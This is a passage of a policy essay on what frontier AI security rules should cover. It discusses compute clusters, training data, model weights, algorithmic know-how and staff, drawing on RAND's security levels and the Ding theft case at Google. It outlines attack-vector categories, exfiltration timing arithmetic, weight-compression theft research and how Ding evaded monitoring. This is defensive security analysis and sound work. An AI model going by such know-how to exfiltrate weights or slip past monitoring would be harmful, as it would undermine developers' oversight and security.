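# What a frontier AI security rule should cover: compute clusters, training data, model weights and staff

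## The question of scope: which assets, which people, against which harms

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and only a few companies, the frontier developers, have the money and hardware to train them. A security rule for these companies may be a law, a technical standard, a term in a government contract or a voluntary commitment. It requires a developer to guard certain things, the protected assets, against theft, tampering or disruption. The scope of the rule is the full set of assets, systems and people it covers. If the scope is too narrow, an attacker can get in through something the rule leaves out, and if it is too wide, the developer spends money and staff time guarding things whose loss would do little harm.

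In 2023 Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies, in *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, tried to settle the scope in one short list. They wrote the document for a competition in AI governance, and it binds no one. They had in mind attackers with the persistence and resources of a nation-state, against whom, they argued, even security that is strong by the standards of the software industry would not hold. (RAND, a US research organisation, grades protection by the strength of attacker it could withstand, on a scale from SL1 to SL5 that the section on model weights explains.) Inside a company that develops frontier models, they would apply new security practices only to the systems and people involved in developing and deploying those models. They name five:

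- the compute clusters that train the models
- the training data
- the model weights
- technical employees who work on frontier models
- non-technical employees "connected to" frontier models

Costafreda-Fu and colleagues limit the scope to hold down the cost and inconvenience of the new practices and to concentrate protection where developers most need it. The practices they want to borrow from nuclear power and nuclear weapons are insider threat programmes, air-gapping (running a system with no connection to outside networks) and, as models grow more capable, regular staff reviews of the kind the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Such strict controls strengthen the case for a narrow scope, since it is hard to imagine Amazon, one of the companies covered, applying them to its whole workforce. But Costafreda-Fu and colleagues don't estimate what the controls would cost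 within their chosen scope or how much a wider one would add, so their case rests on judgement.

### What the five items are

A compute cluster consists of chips, the networks that link them, the systems that manage them and the buildings that house them. Developers train models on clusters by feeding in training data (text, images, code and other examples) and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers, the model weights, encode what the model can do. The 2023 proposal calls them parameters. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

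Model weights are the easiest of the three assets to steal. They hold the product of an expensive training run in files that anyone with access can copy and send, leaving the original in place. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues point out that someone who holds the weights can retrain the model for malicious purposes and publish it online. Training data raises concerns about trust as much as secrecy. The same researchers would have developers verify where the data came from and what it contains, remove dangerous material, and encrypt the rest in storage and in transit. A compute cluster can't be sent over a network, but it has a fixed location and stops working without power and cooling.

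The proposal's scope sentence extends to deployment, which means running the finished model for its users, but the only clusters on its list are those used for training. This gap matters little for theft, since the list covers the weights wherever they are stored. It matters more for tampering and disruption, because an attacker could alter or shut down the servers that answer users' requests without going near the training cluster. The proposal links to *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. That post avoids the gap by recommending its main control for all systems that developers use to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models.

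The remaining two items are groups of people. Technical employees build and run the models and the systems around them. Non-technical staff work in support, finance, legal, recruiting, facilities and executive management.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security specialists classify a harm by the property that the asset loses. Theft compromises an asset's confidentiality, tampering its integrity, and disruption its availability. These harms affect some of a developer's assets more than others.

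Former Google engineer Linwei Ding's case is an example of theft. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade secrets theft for taking hundreds of confidential documents containing know-how about AI chip technology.

The tampering case is based on allegations by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed a doctoral intern surnamed Tian in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's claim that Tian interfered with a model training project that June and July because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)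 describes the alleged method as code manipulation and unauthorised modification, and notes that Tian did not immediately respond to messages. ByteDance says its official projects were not harmed. If its account is right, the target was a training job in progress, and damaging it did not require taking data or model weights out of the company.

An attacker can disrupt a data centre without access to its computer systems. In early March 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States, drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that, according to Amazon, drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The company expected a prolonged recovery. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data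 centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. He explained that fences, cameras and controlled entrances protect a data centre from people on the ground but leave its chillers and generators exposed, and that destroying enough chillers can take the whole site offline. These were general cloud facilities, and neither report identifies them as training clusters, so the strikes are only indirect evidence of how an attack might disrupt a frontier training run.

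Even perfect encryption of the model weights would not have helped a developer in any of these cases, so a rule's scope has to name harms as well as assets. A rule to "protect the compute cluster" may mean that nobody should copy files from it, that nobody should alter the jobs running on it, or that it should survive an attack on its cooling plant. The costs of meeting these obligations are very different.

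Costafreda-Fu and colleagues divide the subject another way, by how a breach comes about. They list four types of risk:

- *Accident risk* is an unintentional leak through an error, malfunction or mistake.
- *System risk* is a persistent leak that follows from a flaw in a system's design.
- *Insider risk* is an intentional breach by someone with authorised access to the information.
- *Attack risk* is a breach by outsiders, whether they steal the model, gain access to it, or compromise the data or algorithms behind it.

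The accident and system entries cover only leaks, which are failures of confidentiality. An engineer who mistakenly corrupts a dataset or deletes a checkpoint has leaked nothing, so the scheme has no obvious place for that accident. This may be loose drafting more than a deliberate choice, since the authors call their list probably incomplete and elsewhere expect attackers to try to destroy or disrupt models as well as steal them. But a rule that copied the four definitions would lean heavily towards secrecy.

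### Which developers, which assets, which people

Scope involves three decisions that are easy to run together: which companies the rule covers, which assets inside those companies, and which people.

The 2023 proposal covers any company developing highly capable, general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It lists six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A few pages later it refers to "all 7 leading companies", which suggests that such counts are not firm. It excludes narrow AI, meaning models trained for one specific task, and predicts that the number of covered companies will grow as investment does. To estimate what a model might be capable of, it suggests measuring training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, with a qualitative allowance for better algorithms. It also expresses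 the hope that tests of dangerous capabilities will mature enough to judge a given model's risk.

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a later proposal for transparency rules, suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending, to spare start-ups and small developers. Officials can check these figures in a company's accounts, but the figures measure the company's size, which is only a proxy for what a thief could do with its model. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues predicted that better training algorithms would make the capabilities of 2023 cheaper to reproduce. A fixed spending threshold will then miss some developers whose models would once have counted as frontier models, which is one reason Anthropic wants the numbers reviewed periodically.

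The decision about assets comes next, and it can be narrow even for the largest company. The 2023 proposal covers Amazon as a developer, but not its warehouses or retail website. The same wording would cover most of the business at a company that does little except build frontier models.

The decision about people is harder, because people move between systems and carry what they know with them. Security specialists call a person with authorised access an insider. An insider may misuse that access, or someone else may trick or coerce them into using it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts as an insider anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. It also covers unintended harm, such as when an insider opens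 an infected attachment or lets a stranger follow them through a secure door.

The 2023 proposal is narrower, since its insider risk covers only intentional breaches and its list covers only employees. CISA counts a contractor's cleaner with a badge to the server hall as an insider, but the proposal's list does not include the cleaner. An employee deceived by an outsider is also hard to classify, because the event is partly a mistake and partly an attack. CISA is increasingly concerned about this kind of deception. It revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports new material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, on remote work and on visitor screening.

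### Two controls that change who matters

Two controls recur in nearly every rule for frontier developers, and both affect how many people a rule needs to bind.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies the principle to users and to the processes that act on their behalf, so a script that backs up one folder should be unable to read the others. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 people and 40 of them need to read the model weights. Under least privilege, the other 1,960 cannot read the weights, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts does not get the weights directly, though the thief may still use that account to reach one of the 40.

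Two-person authorisation applies to people who do have access. NIST calls it *dual authorization* and requires at least two authorised people to be present and act before certain resources can be reached. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, since a second person who approves every request without understanding it adds only delay. Anthropic's 2023 post calls the practice two-party control and describes how it works in a software company. No one has standing access to the critical systems, so an engineer asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic claimed that even young AI companies without large resources could do this. It later listed two-party authorisation among the security measures it introduced under ASL-3, a tier of its own safety policy, along with limits on how much data can flow out of its systems.

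The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends both controls to the industry. The Forum, an association of frontier developers, values them as protection against negligence as well as sabotage, since requiring two administrators for a critical task makes both less likely. The brief also recommends separation of duties, which divides a task among people or teams so that no single one can carry out an operation with broad effects. If such controls had governed changes to the training code at ByteDance, a lone intern would have needed a colleague's approval for each change. These controls are weaker against insiders who collude, and they don't protect against drone attacks.

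These controls are useful for setting scope because they follow access, not job titles. A developer that knows exactly who can reach each protected asset can apply strict rules to those people and leave most others alone. The method fails when the asset is something a person knows, because an administrator cannot take that knowledge away.

### Two gaps in the 2023 list

The list's five items leave out algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build models. These exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. The omission is strange given the proposal's own evidence. Its definition of attack risk mentions compromised algorithms, and its passage on measuring models cites research on computer vision in which better algorithms did as much every nine months as doubling the computing budget. If that holds even roughly for frontier models, a rival who steals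 the methods needs much less hardware. Anthropic's post of the same year asked governments and developers to protect models, weights and "the research that feeds into them". The list may protect know-how indirectly, since it covers the technical employees who have it, but vetting those employees does not identify which design documents a company should lock up, and Ding took documents.

The other gap is that Costafreda-Fu and colleagues never define "connected to", so it is unclear how many people are in scope. Read strictly, the phrase covers a project manager or lawyer assigned to a frontier model team but not the support worker who resets an engineer's password, even though that worker can hand an attacker the engineer's access. Read broadly, it covers anyone whose account, badge or conversation could lead to a protected asset. At a company devoted to frontier models, that is almost everyone,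 so limiting the scope would avoid little of the cost and inconvenience it is meant to avoid.

Loose wording did little damage in 2023, because the paper allowed for years of voluntary practice before anyone enforced a rule. Its timetable was a survey of companies by 2025, adoption by three companies by 2026, an industry-wide commitment by 2027 and government enforcement by 2030. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all legislated ahead of that schedule, as the section on civil law sets out. A company facing a regulator needs to know before a breach whether its recruiters are "connected to" a model, rather than deciding case by case as it could when policing itself.

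## Model weights: RAND's security levels and the 2026 control set

The narrowest security rule would protect only the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) made the main case for starting there, calling the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. It covered only the risk that somebody steals, copies or imitates them. RAND considered tampering, disruption, and the secrecy of training data, source code and model design important too, but left them out of the report's scope.

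### Why the weights come first

RAND's first reason is that stealing the weights spares a rival the cost of building the model. Building a frontier model takes chips, data and training techniques, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers are arranged). RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy would also run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. These prices are from 2024 or earlier, but building a model still costs far more than running a stolen one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare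 and colleagues, 2026) puts the development cost of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than the architecture or training data. Many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them could memorize it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it. The weights are a very large set of files, and most people who work with them need only the model's answers. A developer can therefore give staff access through a program that returns those answers and blocks copying of the files.

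RAND limited its case for protecting weights to models whose weights are critical to secure, and saw no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already published. A rule based on this argument must first specify which models are dangerous or valuable enough to protect, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk from models as a field still in its infancy.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors and five levels

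To find out what protection would take, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for attacks that had worked in practice. The result was a list of 38 attack vectors in nine groups. An attack vector here is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs several of them to get the whole way. The groups are:

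- running unauthorised code
- stealing or misusing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going round it, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data or networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired

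Few of these have much to do with AI. The AI group includes distillation, which needs no break-in because the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers.

RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in the category below, and each security level is the protection needed against the matching category.

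| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Who is in the category | Some measures RAND added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and better hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professional, opportunistic attacks of moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups pursuing low-priority targets | Weights only on servers, visitor logs |
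| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on data leaving, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

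A company at SL3 has also done everything required at SL1 and SL2. RAND defines the first four levels by whether the system can "likely" thwart the attackers in question. Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of the attackers at that level.

The security level also affects how a rule treats employees. The threat at SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 trains its staff and tests whether they follow the rules, but it doesn't have to design its defences on the assumption that an employee may steal the weights until SL3.

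RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the ratings to assign security measures to levels. If a vector scored above 1 for a category, the measures against it belonged at the corresponding level or lower. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher for states. A company that worries only about criminals and its own employees would still have to defend against the other 30.

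The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND reported a "center of mass" of their opinions rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. Above SL3, they disagreed about basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals.

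### Company security since 2024

RAND described company security as of mid-2024. It understood that many organisations had adopted many of the lower-level measures, and judged that none could achieve SL5. It also counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This doesn't contradict RAND's count, because a leak need not be a theft. It is also weak evidence that the weights are safe, since RAND noted in 2024 that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Bengio and colleagues also found that defences varied widely among developers. Some had committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders,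 while others had made no public security commitment. They expected that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that others, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years.

Public commitments can also be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company that bases its plans for weight security on RAND's 2024 recommendations. The company promises to act "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas it has listed, and to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers first and state attackers eventually. An outsider could not tell from that promise whether the company had reached SL3, and the paper gave it no marks for quantified security thresholds.

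The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3, but this is not the result of an audit. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A rule aimed only at theft of the weights could miss this kind of breach, because someone can use a model without copying its weights. But the group got in through a supplier, which is one of RAND's nine categories of attack vectors.

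### The SL3 control set of August 2026

The 2024 levels came with lists of suggested measures, which RAND offered as information and expressly not as a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, turns one level into 262 security controls, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and are meant to defend against organised cybercriminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

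If RAND's timetable is right, a legislator could require SL3 and give companies a year to comply, which would not be reasonable for SL5. But the timetable only estimates what is feasible, and RAND has no power to make anyone adopt the controls. RAND's decision to write such a plan in 2026 also gives a little reason to doubt that frontier companies are already at SL3, though they may have reached it in other ways, or the plan may be mainly for companies that have not.

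An SL3 rule reaches well beyond the servers that hold the weights, as RAND's 2024 benchmark for the same level shows:

- *Researchers and engineers.* Authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. The code behind that software must be simple and use as little outside code as possible.
- *People who approve access.* Sensitive operations need authorisation from more than one person, the same two-party control that Anthropic recommended in 2023.
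- *Suppliers.* The company monitors and secures its whole supply chain, and RAND's examples run from software to the air conditioners.
- *Other employees.* Security training goes to people who have no access to the weights as well as those who do, and an insider threat programme watches for misuse.

RAND also has a separate table of controls for model weights, with more physical and network measures. It includes badges, guards and surveillance where weights are stored, separate network segments for the systems that process them, and regular scanning and patching of network devices. The table also addresses risks other than theft, with digital signatures that reveal tampering and backups that let a company recover lost weights. But each backup is another copy to guard, and targeting a less secure copy is one of the 38 attack vectors.

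NIST is developing its own version of this exercise, a planned series of "overlays" that select controls from the same catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. The components they address include training and test data as well as model weights. A regulator that waits for NIST would therefore get a wider asset list than one that adopts RAND's.

### Why size helps the defender

Weights suit concentrated protection because the files are large, so limiting outgoing traffic can greatly slow their theft. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An attacker with a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it out in a little over 13 minutes. If the defender limits all outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte a second, the same transfer takes about 12 days.

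A 13-minute transfer may finish before anyone reads an alert, but a 12-day transfer gives a security team many chances to notice data going somewhere it shouldn't. Servers can still do useful work under the limit, since a megabyte a second carries roughly 170,000 words of English text, though very little video. But a 50-kilobyte document describing how to train the model would get through in a twentieth of a second. A company can gather its weights in one place and control what leaves it, but know-how is far harder to contain, as RAND observes in extending its framework to algorithmic insights.

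The 12-day estimate assumes that the attacker has only one way out. Ten unwatched exits at the same speed would cut the time to little more than a day. The estimate also assumes that the attacker uses the network, but a limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee who can plug in a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing the weights could shorten a covert transfer from months to days. A rule that fixed a speed limit and took these other conditions for granted would soon be out of date.

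*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check a model's outputs for hidden data, which aims to slow covert copying of the weights from minutes and hours to days and years. The paper presents this as a step from SL3 towards SL4. It is not settled whether limits on outgoing data are practical. RAND recorded a heated debate among its experts in 2024, in which some considered such limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal business, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to business.

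### The dependency argument

Developers have to use the weights, which makes it difficult to protect them with a short, cheap rule that only locks up one large file, limits how fast it can be copied out and exempts the rest of the company.

1. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but in ordinary practice a chip cannot compute with encrypted numbers. To train the model or answer a request, a server must decrypt the weights and load them into memory.
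2. Whoever controls that server, the software running on it or the decryption keys can therefore get at the weights, even without permission to read the files.
3. Those machines depend on others. Engineers write the software on their own computers, an update system installs it, administrators set up the network and outside suppliers provide much of the equipment and code.
4. An attacker who takes over one of these machines, or deceives or bribes one of the people who run them, gains a step towards the server in the first premise.
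5. So a rule that protects only the weights must still cover every system and person with a path to them.

RAND's examples suggest that an attack path that exists on paper can also work in practice, which is the fourth premise and the one a sceptic would question. Attackers who breached LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which would not appear on anyone's list of protected assets. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

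RAND's own benchmarks follow the same logic. They are meant to protect model weights, but only 30 of the 106 measures in the overview tables for SL1 to SL3 are listed under weight security. The rest, more than two-thirds, cover areas such as email, office security, software updates, suppliers and the security team. As early as SL2, RAND asks for regular security training for every employee. An hour of training and a rebuilt interface each count as one measure, so these totals are a poor guide to cost.

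Taken to its limit, the argument has the same fault as the broad reading of "connected to" in the 2023 proposal, because it covers nearly everyone, including customers who query the model. But some routes to the weights take more steps than others, and a developer can block some of them. Copy-resistant interfaces remove most researchers' direct access, and two-party control means that an attacker who compromises one administrator still needs another.

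Confidential computing goes further, because it attacks the second premise. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected region that the server's own administrator cannot read. If it worked fully, a developer could remove many administrators from the list of people who can reach the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was the right next step, but it was not yet ready for production use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, still listed it as work to be done. Among the priorities those leaders considered most important, confidential computing for key AI components ranked fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

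That ranking is not a survey of what companies have installed. Two of its authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also worked on RAND's 2024 report, so it is not fully independent support. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that the firm could profit from some of the recommendations. The recommendations they flag concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private investment, so the conflict is less of a worry for the two hardware items.

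RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for data centres that protect weights in use at SL5, the highest security level. These centres would run finished models but not train them. Their systems would be divided into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND now believes that developers could build such centres with proven technology, a marked change from its view in 2024. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The section on compute clusters examines *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for data centres at this level.

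In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about how many people at an ordinary commercial developer should have access to the model weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argued that better interfaces would ease the trade-off, because researchers who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it lose little by giving up access to the files. A rule could likewise set a strict limit on who may read or export the weights and a looser one on who may use the model. It would still have to cover the engineers who maintain the interface, because anyone who can rewrite that software can remove the restriction on copying.

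## Algorithms and engineering know-how: the theft at Google and RAND's 2026 levels

The files Linwei Ding took from Google contained no model weights, so a rule covering only weights would not have protected them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for AI work: the chip's specifications, the machines and systems that contain it, and the software that manages them. Two cover the systems and software Google uses with graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers. Together, the files described how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training and running large AI models.

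### How Google missed the copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, and the job gave him authorised access to the files. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from the originals into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. This helped him evade immediate detection, probably because monitoring software could not easily link the PDFs to the originals.

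Google had many of the controls that a security rule would require. It required two-factor login, logged file transfers, monitored data leaving its network, and limited access to these trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. It also compared badge scans with network addresses to detect accounts being used far from where their owners had badged in. Google's records of Ding's network activity showed the uploads, but the company did not discover them until 29 December 2023, 19 months after the first one.

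Google had already missed a chance in early December, when it detected a separate upload that Ding had made from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google searched his history only after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. The US Department of Justice's account of the trial, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

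Surveillance footage also showed someone else scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days when he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that this was an intern. The intern helped hide Ding's absence without taking any files, and a rule that binds only people with access to protected assets might not cover someone like that.

### The verdict and the sentence

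Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that they accused Google and the prosecutors of turning company rules into criminal law. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

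According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, half of that verdict, on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand for now. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was.

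Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can't make the know-how secret again, though they may make it harder to exploit.

It is unclear how much use anyone made of the files. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the trial evidence the US Department of Justice describes includes only pitches and plans, not a working machine. The espionage ruling depended on what Ding knew and intended. This greatly affected his possible sentence but didn't change what Google lost, so a security rule has to protect the files regardless of who wants them.

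Of the five items on the 2023 list, "compute clusters" comes closest to covering these files. But Ding copied descriptions of the clusters, so the item covers the files only if it includes design documents. The list probably covered Ding himself as a technical employee, since Google trained and ran its Gemini models on the infrastructure he worked on.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

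RAND's July 2026 paper *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) limits the term "algorithmic insights" to novel know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some of these insights concern training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. A third group makes finished models cheaper to run or gets better answers from them.

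RAND's definition of "algorithmic insights" excludes model weights, raw datasets and compute, so it fits the Google case poorly. Ding's software designs might qualify, because RAND includes improvements to the infrastructure that runs models. It is less clear whether the chip specifications do. Adding "algorithmic insights" in RAND's sense to the 2023 list could still leave out part of what Ding took, so a legislator would do better to name hardware and cluster designs as well.

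A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist at once in code, an internal document, a slide for executives, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. An attacker can steal the code, photograph the slide or get a researcher to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the idea behind the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

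Their list of attack vectors has 44 entries, the 38 from RAND's 2024 report and six new ones:

- risks from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing out information in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen as they work
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The experts RAND consulted rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, social engineering (tricking staff) and former employees. They were most worried about human intelligence, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party. Developers' own AI tools are also a growing concern, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material they have no permission to open.

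### The five insight security levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five categories of attacker as the SL scale. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and the measures for weights at the same level, partly because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company may still aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to defend a given insight against a given attacker, but they take no position on which insights deserve protection.

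The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person and system holds only part of it. It is informal at ISL2, but by ISL5 the divisions extend to buildings, staff and suppliers.

| Level | Main additions for insights | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on key devices, private AI systems for internal tests | Very little |
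| ISL2 | Disk encryption, access according to role, sensitive research shared only with teams that need it | Security training, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal classification, documented compartments with their own non-disclosure agreements, limits on copying text and capturing screens | No personal devices for AI research, no external drives, screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
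| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the outside, encryption between compartments, rooms shielded against radio signals and sound | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications and social media, remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| ISL5 | Isolated and physically hardened facilities, separate suppliers for different compartments, nobody working in two top compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

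ISL3 is the level meant to counter insiders, and several of its measures apply directly to Ding's method. Clipboard controls could have stopped him from pasting text into a notes application, and behavioural monitoring might have flagged a year of uploads to a personal account. Tighter limits on which files he could access might also have reduced the loss, because three of the seven categories of files concerned TPUs, while his duties included software for GPUs.

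But data loss prevention software is also on the ISL3 list, and Google had some. An inspector who checked only that the software existed would have passed Google on that point while the copying went on. A rule that covers know-how therefore has to test whether controls work, for example by having someone try to take a marked document out by an indirect route.

### The burdens at levels 4 and 5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cost little, and say that security-conscious defence contractors already work under constraints like those of ISL3. At ISL4 a developer starts to regulate its employees' lives outside work. Staff must report relationships, have their social media posts reviewed and accept strict limits on foreign travel. They are screened when they leave a secure workspace. They must also take holidays and rotate duties, so that irregularities can be noticed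 while someone else does the job. ISL4 also forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which would be a serious loss at companies where AI now writes much of the code.

At ISL5, all work on the most protected insights takes place in isolated facilities, with no exceptions even when a system fails. These facilities can take years to build and accredit, and a company might need government help with them and with clearing its staff. The section on technical staff discusses the role of nationality in vetting. The rule against working in two top compartments may harm research more than the travel bans do, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

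The burdens are heavy because a developer can protect an idea only by restricting whom the people who understand it talk to, which devices they use and where they travel.

The evidence for the upper levels is thin. RAND consulted 20 experts during and around a workshop in May 2025, but only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the people best placed to judge the damage to research were barely represented. The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Few disputed that the strictest measures would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify them. RAND did not try to put a value on the theft of any particular insight.

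### Whether a rule should cover know-how

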